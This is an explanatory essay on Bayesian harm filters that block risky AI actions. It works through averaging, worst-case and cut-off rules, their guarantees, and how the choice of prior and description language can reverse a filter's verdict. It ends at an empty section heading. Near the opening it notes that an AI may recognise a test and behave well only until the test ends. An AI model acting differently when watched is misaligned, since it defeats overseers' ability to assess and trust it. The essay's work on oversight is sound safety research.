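# How the Choice of Prior and Description Language Affects Cautious AI Decision Rules

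## Theories, priors and filters that block harmful actions

A harm filter, which researchers also call a guardrail, checks each action an AI system proposes, such as running a program or opening a valve. It estimates the probability that the action will lead to harm and rejects the action if the estimate is above a fixed harm threshold, C. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

Tests before release can miss dangerous behaviour. An AI system may fail only in cases that nobody tried, or it may recognise the test and behave well until it ends. Yoshua Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* gives this as the reason to estimate the risk of each action while the system runs. Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that hopes to build a filter that does this.

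The threshold C applies to each action separately, so a value that looks low can still allow a high total risk over many actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) calculate that 25 actions, each with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, lead to disaster about 93 per cent of the time.

Choosing C is easier than estimating the probability of harm to compare with it. Nobody knows the true probability that a new action will do harm, because it depends on how the world works, and usually several theories of the world fit everything seen so far.

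### Theories and their weights

In this setting, a theory is a complete probabilistic account of how observations, including harm, come about. To be complete, it must assign a probability to any run of data and a probability of harm to any proposed action.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system runs the pumps of a town's water supply and proposes to raise the pressure. Under theory A, the pipes are sound, a daily sensor check is abnormal with probability 0.1, and higher pressure would burst a main with probability 0.01. Under theory B, the pipes have corroded, the check is abnormal with probability 0.4, and higher pressure would burst a main with probability 0.30.

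The prior is the weight each theory has before the data come in. Say the engineers give A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2, which makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of A. The likelihood of a theory is the probability that it gave to the data that actually arrived. The posterior is the weight each theory has afterwards, and Bayes' rule connects the three. For two theories it is simplest in odds form, with D standing for the data:

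P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. When one check comes back abnormal, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.4, or one quarter, so the engineers' prior odds of 4 to 1 become 4 × 1/4 = 1, or even odds.

The most obvious filter averages the theories' probabilities of harm, weighting each by that theory's posterior probability. Before the reading, the average is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.068. After the reading, each theory has a weight of one half, so the average is 0.155. If C is 0.10, the filter allows the pressure increase before the reading and blocks it afterward.

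This is how the method should work, but the result depended heavily on the starting odds. An engineer who began at 16 to 1 in favour of sound pipes would be at 4 to 1 after the same abnormal reading, with an average of 0.068, and would be allowed to go ahead.

### The committee and its most worried member

Bengio and colleagues illustrate a weakness of averaging with the example of a committee of wise people who must decide whether an action is safe. Each member has a theory of the world, and all the theories are equally compatible with the data. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose.

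Averaging gives each member of the committee an equal vote, which works well when the majority agrees with the member whose theory is correct. Suppose nine of ten members put the probability of harm at 0.01 and the tenth puts it at 0.50. The average is 0.059, which is below a threshold C of 0.10, so the action goes ahead. If the tenth member has the correct theory, the committee has accepted five times the risk it meant to allow.

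The alternative is to use the highest risk estimate given by any theory under consideration. The correct theory is one of them, so the highest estimate cannot be lower than the correct one. If the highest estimate is below C, then the true risk is also below C, whichever theory is correct.

A Bayesian can fairly object that 0.059 is the right number. If each member has a one in ten chance of being correct, then 0.059 is the probability of harm given everything the committee knows, and the highest figure overstates it. I think the best reply is that this kind of error does not average out over many decisions, because the same theory is true every time. If the tenth member is right, every action of that type carries a 50 per cent risk, and the committee will keep approving such actions until it learns from the resulting harm. A town might accept that for a burst water main, but the argument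 for caution is strongest for harms that leave nobody able to learn from them.

In any large collection of theories, at least one will predict catastrophe from every action, so a filter that blocked an action whenever any theory predicted harm would block everything. The filter must therefore use the credible theory that assigns the highest probability of harm, where a theory's credibility is its posterior weight. Several exact cut-off rules can determine which theories are credible enough. Even with a cut-off, Bengio and colleagues warn, some simple theories may fit an arbitrarily large body of data and still class harmless actions as harmful. They list overcaution first among their unsolved problems.

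The paper also reports a small experiment on how filters and thresholds interact. A simulated player chose among the ten arms of a slot machine for up to 25 turns. Each arm's average payout depended on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, and the player started with equal weight on all 1,024 possible strings. If a payout went above a certain level, the machine exploded and the game ended, so seeking reward conflicted directly with safety. The averaging filter had no explosions when the threshold C was small and frequent ones when it was larger. A "cheating" filter, which knew the true string, generally let the player collect more reward than the averaging filter. Yet even the cheating filter allowed many explosions at a C of 0.1, because a risk of up to 10 per cent per turn can compound to 93 per cent over 25 turns. The cautious filters ranged from lax to blocking nearly every action, depending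 on the cut-off for credibility.

The equal starting weights affect how far these results generalize. They are an obvious neutral prior for 1,024 strings of the same length, but theories about the real world do not come in such a list, so somebody has to decide how much weight each one gets at the start.

### Weighting theories by their length

In February 2024, Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposed a "Scientist AI" that would hold many explanations of its data at once, whereas an ordinary neural network in effect settles on one. The AI would reject an action if any plausible theory predicted that it would cause major harm. For the prior, Bengio suggested writing theories as computer programs and favouring the short ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

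The description length L of a theory is the number of bits, zeros and ones, that it takes to state the theory in a given description language. A simplicity prior is any prior that favours simpler theories, and the usual version gives each theory a weight proportional to 2 to the power minus L:

P(theory) ∝ 2^(−L)

We can interpret the formula as the chance of writing a particular program by tossing a fair coin, with heads for one and tails for zero. The chance that L tosses produce a particular L-bit program is 2^(−L).

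Each extra bit therefore halves a theory's weight. If sound pipes take 10 bits to describe and corroded pipes take 12, the prior odds are 2 to the power 2, or the 4 to 1 that the engineers started with. One more bit in the description of corroded pipes would make the odds 8 to 1. A real theory of a water system would take far more than 10 bits, but only the difference in length affects the odds. Evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of two offsets one bit of length, so the abnormal sensor reading, which shifted them by a factor of four, offset two bits.

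Each extra bit halves a theory's weight, so twenty extra bits cut it by a factor of about a million. Twenty bits is less than three typed characters at eight bits each.

Not everyone accepts that safety decisions should favor short theories. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that Occam's razor is an imprecise guide because its usual statements leave "simplicity" undefined, and that its relevance to decision making is "obscure". The formula answers the first objection, since a theory's length in bits is definite once the language is fixed. The second objection still stands, as far as I can see, because a theory's length has nothing to do with how bad it would be to wrongly ignore it.

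Later papers still use the idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a longer plan for the Scientist AI, has the system withhold an answer if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a preset threshold. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call for a broad, "epistemically neutral" prior, such as one biased towards short descriptions. Their filter compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it does not answer, and withholds the answer when the difference is too large. None of this is in use yet. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, which will first be used to monitor other companies' AI systems and block actions whose risk exceeds a threshold.

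### If the true theory is missing

The committee argument assumed that one member held the correct theory. Similarly, the formal results require that the true theory belong to the class of theories under consideration and have a prior weight greater than zero. Bayes' rule multiplies a theory's prior weight by the likelihood of the data, so a theory that starts with zero weight stays at zero no matter how much data is collected.

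Bengio and colleagues illustrate the failure with three coins. The first lands heads with probability p, where p is between one half and 1. The second lands heads with probability 1 − p, and the third is fair. The prior puts half its weight on each of the biased coins and none on the fair one, but the fair coin produces the data.

The posterior swings between near-certainty in one coin and near-certainty in the other, instead of staying near fifty-fifty, where the two biases would at least average out to the right answer. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the heads-biased coin by p / (1 − p), and each tail divides them by the same amount, so the odds depend on the running difference between heads and tails. With a fair coin, that difference is a random walk, which goes arbitrarily far in both directions infinitely often. For example, 55 heads and 45 tails is an ordinary result for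 100 tosses of a fair coin, but if p = 0.9, it gives odds of 9 to the power 10, about 3.5 billion to 1, for the heads-biased coin. Later, tails will lead by 10, and the odds will favour the tails-biased coin just as strongly.

Suppose a harm filter uses this posterior, and an action does harm whenever the coin lands tails. The true probability of harm is 0.5, but after those 100 tosses the averaging rule estimates it at 0.1. Taking the worst case does not help either, because any sensible cut-off excludes a theory that trails by billions to one. The filter's estimate is five times too low, the posterior puts almost all its weight on the theory that produces it, and further tosses never correct the error.

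When the true theory is not among those considered, the posterior at best generally concentrates on the theories whose predictions of the data are closest to the true theory's. In this example the two biased coins are equally close, so the posterior never settles on either. A theory that is close to the truth on past data may still be badly wrong about the harm from a new action.

Much of the appeal of using programs as theories is that they seem unlikely to leave out the truth. A program can represent any computable function, and a simplicity prior gives some weight to every program of finite length. Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue along these lines that every known scientific model could be written in a language that combines ordinary words, mathematics and code of unrestricted length. They still list the truth's inclusion among the theories as a requirement, and they grant that the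 posterior can be mistaken if the class of theories is wrong or the prior is bad. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise presents the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

I find the defence persuasive against the worry that the true theory has zero prior weight, but much less so against the worry that its weight is very small. A true theory that takes 300 bits more to state than some false rival starts at odds of about 1 to 10^90 against that rival. It is in the class and has positive weight, but it would need the equivalent of 150 abnormal sensor readings, at two bits each, to draw level. Until it came near, a filter with a cut-off could easily exclude it. Bengio deals with this by assuming that the correct theory has a "reasonable and finite description length".

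The 2024 proposal measures a theory's length "in some language" without naming one. The same theory can be short in one language and long in another, so the choice of language can affect which theories count as reasonable. Bengio remarks that theories humans already have would have an advantage, since a program could cite the scientific paper or encyclopaedia entry, which is true if the language comes with a library of those texts. A related worry appears in *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* (2020), which allows that different intelligent systems might use different measures of simplicity and so rate the same hypotheses in "incommensurate ways".

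Suppose two people build harm filters with the same data, the same threshold C and the same rule of relying on whichever credible theory gives the highest probability of harm. They write their theories in different languages, both sensible choices. Would their filters block the same actions?

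## Rules for deciding which theories count as plausible

The two builders would first have to agree on what "credible" means. Researchers have proposed several exact definitions, and two filters with the same candidate theories, weights and threshold can accept different theories if their definitions differ.

Suppose the engineers at the waterworks now have four theories of the pipes. Each gives its own probability that higher pressure will burst a main, and the harm threshold C is 0.10.

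| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 |

The averaging rule sums the last column to get 0.096, so it narrowly allows the pressure increase. Theories 3 and 4 together have a fifth of the weight but contribute nearly nine tenths of that total.

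### Three ways to choose a worst case

In their Proposition 3.3, Bengio and colleagues look for a single theory that is both believable and alarming. The filter multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its probability of harm and finds the theory with the largest product:

selected theory = the theory that maximises P(theory | D) × P(harm | action, theory, D)

Theory 3 has the largest product, 0.045, just ahead of theory 4. The product only determines which theory the filter uses. The filter then compares theory 3's own probability of harm, 0.30, with C and blocks the action.

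The relative cut-off comes from research on imitation. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a program that learns to act as a human demonstrator would. The program consults several models of the demonstrator at once. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it, and with whatever probability is left over it asks the demonstrator to choose. To decide which models to consult, it ranks them by posterior weight and keeps the one in nth place if

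w_n ≥ alpha × (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n)

where w_n is the weight of the model in nth place. In words, a model must hold at least a share alpha of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues use the same test to build the plausible set for a harm filter, which then takes the highest probability of harm in the set.

Let alpha be 0.2. Theory 1 always passes because nothing ranks above it. Theory 2 has 0.30 out of 0.80, or 37.5 per cent, and passes. Theory 3 has 0.15 out of 0.95, or about 16 per cent, and fails. Theory 4 has 5 per cent and also fails. The higher probability of harm under the two remaining theories is 0.02, so the filter allows the action.

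The agent in Cohen and Hutter's (2020) *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* instead goes down the ranking and adds theories until their combined weight exceeds the coverage level, beta. It then follows the plan whose worst expected reward across those theories is highest. A harm filter can use the same set and take the highest probability of harm that any theory in it assigns. If beta is 0.9, the set contains theories 1, 2 and 3, because the first two add up to only 0.80 and the third brings the total to 0.95. The highest probability of harm among them is 0.30, so the filter blocks the action.

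| Rule | Theories that set the estimate | Estimate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | All four, by weight | 0.096 | Allow |
| Largest product | 3 | 0.30 | Block |
| Relative cut-off, alpha = 0.2 | 1 and 2 | 0.02 | Allow |
| Coverage, beta = 0.9 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.30 | Block |

The relative cut-off is meant to be cautious, but it gives the lowest estimate in the table, well below the plain average. If C were 0.05, the averaging rule would block the action and the relative cut-off would allow it. Taking the worst case adds caution only if the set includes the theories with high estimates, and an alpha of 0.2 excludes them. Lowering alpha to 0.15 adds theory 3 to the set and raises the estimate to 0.30, and lowering it to 0.05 also adds theory 4 and raises the estimate to 0.80. The coverage rule is similarly sensitive to its parameter, since raising beta from 0.9 to 0.95 adds theory 4.

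Under these rules, a small change in weight can also change the estimate abruptly, while the average changes smoothly. If five percentage points of weight move from theory 2 to theory 3, the average rises from 0.096 to 0.110, but the relative cut-off's estimate rises from 0.02 to 0.30, because theory 3 now holds 21 per cent of the relevant weight and enters the set.

The relative cut-off and the coverage rule both work down from the top of the ranking, but they can stop in very different places. If 10,000 theories have equal weights, the nth theory holds 1/n of the combined weight of the first n. A relative cut-off with an alpha of 0.01 therefore stops at the hundredth theory and excludes 99 per cent of the posterior, while a coverage rule with a beta of 0.9 continues to the 9,001st. Which hundred theories the relative cut-off includes depends on how the program breaks ties.

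### The largest product, given enough data

The largest-product rule is guaranteed to rank the true theory above every rival from some point on, provided that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, no two theories describe the same distribution, and the true theory has some prior weight. Under these conditions, a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 implies that the true theory's posterior weight tends to 1.

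After that point, the rule cannot underestimate the risk. Write w* and h* for the true theory's posterior weight and probability of harm, and w' and h' for those of the theory that the rule selects. Then

w* × h' ≥ w' × h' ≥ w* × h*

The first step holds because no theory has more weight than the true one. The second holds because the selected theory has the largest product. Dividing both ends by w* leaves h' ≥ h*, so the filter's estimate is at least the true risk.

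It is hard to know when that point has come, because the proposition establishes that a suitable amount of data exists but doesn't specify the amount, which depends on the prior. Bengio and colleagues note that the log of the posterior odds between the true theory and a rival starts at the log of the prior odds, then climbs at a fixed average rate per observation. In the earlier example of the daily sensor check, an abnormal reading had probability 0.4 if the pipes had corroded and 0.1 if they were sound. If they have corroded, each check adds about 0.45 bits on average to the log odds of corrosion. A prior that put corrosion 20 bits behind would take about 45 checks to overcome.

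Until then, the rule can be less cautious than averaging. Suppose one theory has a weight of 0.95 and gives a 0.05 probability of harm, while another has a weight of 0.05 and gives a 0.80 probability. The rule selects the first theory, because its weight times its probability of harm is 0.0475, compared with 0.040 for the second. It therefore estimates the risk at 0.05, while the weighted average is 0.0875. If the threshold C is 0.08, averaging would block the action and the rule would allow it.

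The assumption of independent data also fits an AI agent poorly, because the agent's actions affect what it observes next. The relative cut-off has a guarantee that doesn't require this assumption.

### How far the true theory can fall

The relative cut-off protects against harm as long as the true theory stays in the plausible set, so we need to bound how much posterior weight that theory can lose to misleading data. For example, a fair coin sometimes lands heads ten times in a row, which shifts weight from the theory that it is fair to the theory that it is loaded.

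The proof uses the number W = 1 / (posterior weight of the true theory), which rises when misleading data lower that weight. Under the true theory's probabilities, W never rises on average. Suppose the pipes have corroded and both theories have weight 0.5, so W is 2. With probability 0.4, the next check is abnormal, which raises the corrosion theory's weight to 0.8 and lowers W to 1.25. With probability 0.6, the check is normal, which lowers the theory's weight to 0.4 and raises W to 2.5. The average is 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 2, the same as the starting value.

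The general case takes one line of algebra. Let w_j be the current weight of theory j, let p_j(z) be the probability it gives to the next observation z, and mark the true theory with a star. By Bayes' rule, the next value of W is the sum over j of w_j × p_j(z), divided by w* × p*(z). To average this over what may happen, multiply by p*(z) and add up over z:

expected next W = Σ_z Σ_j w_j × p_j(z) / w* = 1 / w*

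The p*(z) in the denominator cancels, and each theory's probabilities add up to 1, as do the weights, so the current W is left. If the true theory rules out some observation that a rival allows, the sum leaves that observation out, which can only lower the average.

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present one. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if such a quantity is never negative, the chance that it ever reaches a given level is at most its starting value divided by that level. For example, a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair games has at most a one in twenty chance of ever holding twenty dollars. If the chance were greater, the gambler could make a profit on average by stopping at twenty, which fair games do not allow.

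W starts at 1 divided by the true theory's prior weight. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/delta is at most delta, the failure allowance. Because W is the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior weight, this gives Proposition 4.2: with probability at least 1 − delta, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below delta times its prior weight. This bound covers all future times at once, so the total chance of failure stays at most delta however long the filter runs.

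Proposition 4.5 follows almost immediately. Suppose that

alpha < delta × P(true theory)

where P(true theory) is the prior weight. With probability at least 1 − delta, the true theory's posterior weight then stays above alpha. The sum that the cut-off test multiplies by alpha can never exceed 1, so the true theory always passes the test. It is in the plausible set at every moment, and the highest probability of harm in the set cannot be lower than the true one. That holds for every action anyone proposes, at any time. The theories need not even be distinct, so a list with duplicates is still covered.

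Nobody can improve on the factor of delta without further assumptions. Bengio and colleagues show this with two theories about a string of zeros and ones. The first digit is 1 with probability delta under the true theory and with certainty under its rival. Under both theories, all later digits are fair coin tosses. If delta is 0.05 and the true theory starts with a weight of 0.01, a first digit of 1 cuts that weight to about 0.0005, and later digits leave it unchanged. This happens 5 per cent of the time, which is exactly the allowed failure rate.

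The largest-product rule can also work without independent data, but its bound on the true risk is then usually too loose to be useful. The bound is the largest product divided by both delta and the true theory's prior weight. For the four theories, the largest product is 0.045. If the true theory had a prior weight of 0.30 and delta were 0.05, the bound would be 0.045 / (0.05 × 0.30) = 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Bengio and colleagues prefer the relative cut-off for this reason, though they warn that its plausible set is much harder to approximate by machine learning than the posterior alone.

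### The weight that nobody knows

The guarantee depends on the prior through the condition on alpha. A designer picks alpha and delta, but the inequality also includes the prior weight of the true theory, and the designer does not know which theory is true. No weight exceeds 1, so alpha must at least be smaller than delta. The alpha of 0.2 in the four-theory case therefore gives no guarantee at any failure rate below 20 per cent, whatever the prior. If the four theories had started with equal weights of 0.25, a delta of 0.05 would require an alpha below 0.0125. All four theories would then pass the test, and the estimate would be 0.80 instead of 0.02.

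With a simplicity prior, alpha must be halved for every additional bit in the description of the truth. Cohen and colleagues recommend an alpha "a few orders of magnitude below" the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy, and they accept that programmers will have to estimate that weight. They also say there are no clear criteria for choosing the programming language in which to measure description length. If programmers underestimate that length by ten bits, they will set alpha about a thousand times too high.

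A system can still be useful with a tiny alpha. Cohen and colleagues tested theirs, an imitator, on an invented travel agency where an employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom quits if there is clear evidence that the recommendations no longer suit them. The imitator considered about half a million models of the employee, with alpha set to 10^−14. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked the employee for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. A recommendation was due in only three eighths of the steps, and the imitator asked for help in about 4 per cent of those.

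If all the models started with equal weights, each weight would have been about 2 × 10^−6, and this alpha would correspond to a failure allowance of about five in a billion. The result is encouraging, but the set-up favored a cautious learner because the imitator, whenever it was unsure, could ask somebody who always knew the answer, and each reply taught it more about the true model.

### The guarantee for the coverage rule

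Cohen and Hutter's agent can also ask for help, from a mentor who is either a person or a program already known to be safe. Their Theorem 11 concerns any event E that has not happened yet. E might be some catastrophe that the designers never thought of, provided that a program within set limits of time and memory could recognise it from the record of actions and observations. The theorem gives a minimum for the probability that the agent never brings about E for the first time by an action of its own:

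P(agent never causes E first) ≥ 1 − (1 − beta) / (c_E × w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true theory, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event E. Their product is the prior weight of a variant of the true theory in which all reward stops once E happens.

The proof uses a close relative of Ville's inequality to limit how far the variant's weight can fall. The theories outside the coverage set have a combined weight of less than 1 − beta, so any theory with more weight than that must be in the set. While the variant is in the set, the agent's worst-case estimate of the reward for causing E is zero, so the agent chooses another action or turns to the mentor.

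The sum in the theorem is easy to do and the result is sobering. Suppose c_E × w is 2^(−100), about 8 × 10^−31, and the designers accept a 1 per cent chance of failure. They then need

1 − beta < 0.01 × 2^(−100) ≈ 8 × 10^−33

which makes beta a decimal point followed by 32 nines and then a 2. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits and would round it to 1. Yet a hundred bits is only about twelve typed characters, far less than anyone would need to describe a water system. The relative cut-off does no better, because a true theory with a prior weight of 2^(−100) would need an alpha below the same 8 × 10^−33.

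A set that wide includes many absurd theories. If every theory's prior weight is exactly 2^(−L), then before any data arrive the set must contain every theory of 106 bits or fewer. If one of them predicts disaster from every action, the filter would block every action until the data ruled that theory out.

Cohen and Hutter call the factor w "less of a bother than it appears". They suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. By then the true theory may hold a large share of the weight. This is an improvement, and the same restart would work for the relative cut-off. But it raises only w and leaves the constant c_E unchanged, because a record in which E never happens fits the true theory and its variant equally well. The designers would also still have to guess how much weight the true theory had gained, since they would not know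 which of the leading theories was true.

The paper also proves that the cautious agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability that the agent asks for help tends to zero. These results apply to an idealised agent in the limit of infinite time, so they do not show how long it takes to become useful. The agent's calculations are also feasible only for very simple collections of theories.

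### What alpha did in the slot-machine experiment

The exploding slot machine experiment shows how the choice of alpha can hurt results in a short task. The machine has a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, and each of its ten arms has a known string of the same length. An arm's average payout is the number of positions where both its string and the hidden string have a 1. Individual payouts are normally distributed around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The machine explodes when a payout exceeds the best arm's average.

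Pulling the best arm therefore causes an explosion half the time. An arm whose average is one point lower causes one about 16 per cent of the time, and an arm two points lower about 2.3 per cent. The player favours arms it expects to pay well but doesn't always choose the best. An episode also ends early if the filter rejects every arm. Bengio and colleagues averaged deaths and rewards over 10,000 episodes for different values of C.

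With C at 0.1, the filter given the hidden string permits only arms at least two points below the best, so the risk is at most 2.3 per cent per pull, or about 44 per cent over 25 pulls. With a small enough C, this filter allowed no deaths. At larger values of C, the averaging filter allowed slightly more deaths than this one.

With the relative cut-off and an alpha close to 1, the filter used little more than the leading theory, so the player soon blew itself up and collected little reward. With alpha close to 0, the filter rejected almost every action, and both deaths and rewards were low even with a more permissive C. Intermediate values of alpha performed about as well as averaging. The largest-product filter was about as conservative as the relative cut-off with a very low alpha, but the experiment violated both of its assumptions, because the observations were not independent and different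 hidden strings could describe the same machine.

In this experiment the designers know the quantity that is missing everywhere else. The true string starts with a weight of exactly 1/1,024. A failure allowance of 0.05 then requires

alpha < 0.05 / 1,024 ≈ 4.9 × 10^−5

which lies at the end of the range where the filter rejected almost everything. An alpha of 0.01 would be about 200 times too large. Above 1/1,024, or roughly 0.001, the guarantee is empty, because the failure allowance would have to exceed 1. The middling values that left the player both alive and reasonably well paid had no proof behind them.

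The set-up may explain why the guaranteed values did so badly. With equal weights and an alpha below 0.001, the plausible set on the first turn contains all 1,024 strings. For any given arm, one of these strings matches the arm's own, and under that string the arm gives its highest possible reward. Nearly every arm therefore looks explosive in the worst case. If the filter rejects all ten, the episode ends before the player has made any observation that might have cleared one of them. The restaurant imitator did not have this problem because it learned something each time it held back.

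The guarantee is also much more pessimistic than the cut-off's results in testing. In a separate test, Bengio and colleagues had a player pull arms at random, with no filter and without explosions ending the game. They counted how often the cut-off's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For large values of alpha, it was high enough far more often than the proof guarantees. That is a reasonable argument for choosing alpha by testing, but this kind of test works only in a simulation, because it requires knowing the true risk.

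Bengio and colleagues tested only a uniform prior, so their experiment doesn't show what happens under other priors. A prior that favoured some strings could have given the true string a much lower weight. At a weight of 2^(−20), for example, alpha would have to be below about 5 × 10^−8. Another such prior could equally have given the true string one of the highest weights, which would have allowed a far larger alpha.

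### Comparing an answer with no answer

The 2026 Scientist AI filter, which compares the odds of harm with and without an answer, takes no worst case over theories. As Bengio and colleagues define it, a trained predictor supplies both probabilities of harm and the filter compares their log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The filter withholds the answer if

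log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≥ log-odds margin

The paper calls this margin alpha, but the margin is unrelated to the relative cut-off. A margin of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, would withhold any answer that at least doubled the odds of harm.

Suppose the four theories are judging an answer instead of a change in pressure, so that the average probability of harm after release is 0.096. If the probability without the answer is 0.02, releasing it multiplies the odds by about 5.2. The difference in log-odds is 1.65, and the filter withholds the answer. If the probability without the answer is 0.08, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.2, the difference is 0.20, and the filter releases it. A filter with a fixed threshold C would make the same decision in both cases.

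As the paper acknowledges, the comparison makes sense only if staying silent is safe. It calls for a separate analysis when withholding an answer could itself cause harm, such as when someone asks how to stop a leak. It also distinguishes the margin for each answer from the acceptable risk for the whole deployment, because small increases can accumulate, as they can under C. If the increases simply added up, 25 answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 would multiply the odds by about 12. The proposal therefore requires a separate check on total risk and suggests that designers might divide a fixed risk budget among a limited number of answers.

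This filter handles the choice of theories as the averaging rule does, because the predictor is meant to match the posterior, in which an alarming theory counts in proportion to its weight. In the four-theory case, theory 4 contributes 0.04 to the estimate after release. If the prior had given it a tenth of the weight relative to the others, it would have contributed about 0.004 and the average would have been about 0.063. The paper's safety theorem compares the predictor with this posterior, but does not establish whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards.

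## How a change of description language reverses a verdict

The way people write down a set of possibilities can change the prior even when they know nothing else. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a closed box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. A code that first separates fruit from vegetables, then apples from oranges, needs one bit for the carrot and two for each fruit, so the carrot gets a probability of one half. A code with a single letter for each object gives the carrot a probability of one third.

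The two filter builders are in a similar position. But if each of their languages can express every computer program, the lengths they give a theory can differ only by a limited amount. This limit is the standard defence against the charge that description length is arbitrary.

### A translator of fixed length

Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each found the result in the 1960s, as Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) recount in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* It relies on interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. Someone with an interpreter for language 2 written in language 1 can put it in front of any language 2 program and run the combination in language 1.

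To prove the theorem, number all the possible programming languages and build a language U whose programs have two parts. The first part is a row of e zeros followed by a one, which tells the computer to use language number e. The second part is an ordinary program in that language. If the shortest program for some theory takes L_e bits in language e, then U has a program for the same theory that is only e + 1 bits longer:

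L_U(theory) ≤ L_e(theory) + e + 1

U may also have a shorter program of its own, so the formula has an inequality sign. The extra e + 1 bits are the same for every theory, however complicated. If languages 1 and 2 can each take in the other's programs like this, let the language constant, c, be the length of the longer of the two interpreters. Then

|L_1(theory) − L_2(theory)| ≤ c, for every theory

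This is the invariance theorem.

The invariance theorem requires slightly more of a language than the ability to run every program. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes a universal machine that accepts programs only as tally marks. A 20-bit program then takes more than a million marks, and a 21-bit program takes about twice as many, so the difference in length has no fixed bound. The theorem applies to languages that can include a program from another language without lengthening that program, and Bédard gives Lisp and Python as an example.

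A simplicity prior also needs self-delimiting programs, which mark their own ends, because otherwise the weights can add up to infinity. Suppose a program prints a theory and ignores anything typed after it. There are 2^n ways to add n more bits, and each reduces the weight by a factor of 2^n. The extended programs of each length therefore have the same total weight as the original, and the sum over all lengths is infinite. If no complete program is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^(−L) over all programs, where L is a program's length in bits, is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality. Bédard shows that the invariance theorem also holds for self-delimiting programs, with the same proof.

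### From bits to odds

If a new language changes a theory's length L by at most c bits, the theory's weight 2^(−L) changes by at most a factor of 2^c. The odds between two theories can change by up to a factor of 2^(2c), because the new language might add c bits to one and remove c bits from the other. With c equal to 3, odds of 8 to 1 could rise as high as 512 to 1 or fall as low as 1 to 8.

Bédard calls the constant irrelevant for long enough strings. This is right about length, since three bits in a million hardly matter. But in a prior, three extra bits for one theory change its odds against another by a factor of eight, whether the theories take ten bits or ten million.

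Kolmogorov expected the complexities given by "reasonable" languages to agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote his conclusion that the complexity of *War and Peace* is then, for practical purposes, a definite number. A few hundred bits are negligible for a novel that takes millions, but in a prior, a difference of one hundred bits changes a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about 10^30.

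The computer scientist John Tromp designed a language to keep such constants small. *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives a universal machine that takes 232 bits and an interpreter for Brainfuck, a programming language with eight commands, that takes 829 bits. The interpreter is written in a version of Tromp's language that handles data in bytes, so any theory needs at most 829 more bits in that version than in Brainfuck. Tromp leaves writing an interpreter for his language in Brainfuck as an exercise.

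A difference of 829 bits can change a weight by a factor of more than 10^249, so the limit barely constrains it. The actual change in the odds may be far smaller. If both theories need the whole interpreter, both grow by 829 bits and the odds between them stay the same. The odds change only if the two theories' lengths change by different amounts, and the theorem does not show how large that difference is. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) makes a similar point, that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice and that the theorem gives no information about how quickly two measures come to agree. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the dependence on the chosen machine "a fundamental problem" for short sequences.

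A biased language is easy to build. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to copy an existing language and add one very short program that stands for a long, favoured one. One way is to put a single bit at the front of every program. If the bit is 0, the computer runs the rest as before, and if it is 1, the computer runs the favoured program. The favoured program now takes one bit, every other program is one bit longer, and the new language can still express every program.

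Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, accept that any string can be given a complexity of 1 in this way, but they call it a "philosophical nuisance" that arises only in pathological designs. They suggest accepting a language as natural if it has a short interpreter in some agreed reference language, which would exclude a language with a million-bit secret built in. But a test loose enough to accept interpreters of several hundred bits cannot detect a three-bit bias, which can be enough to reverse a safety decision.

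### One valve and two languages

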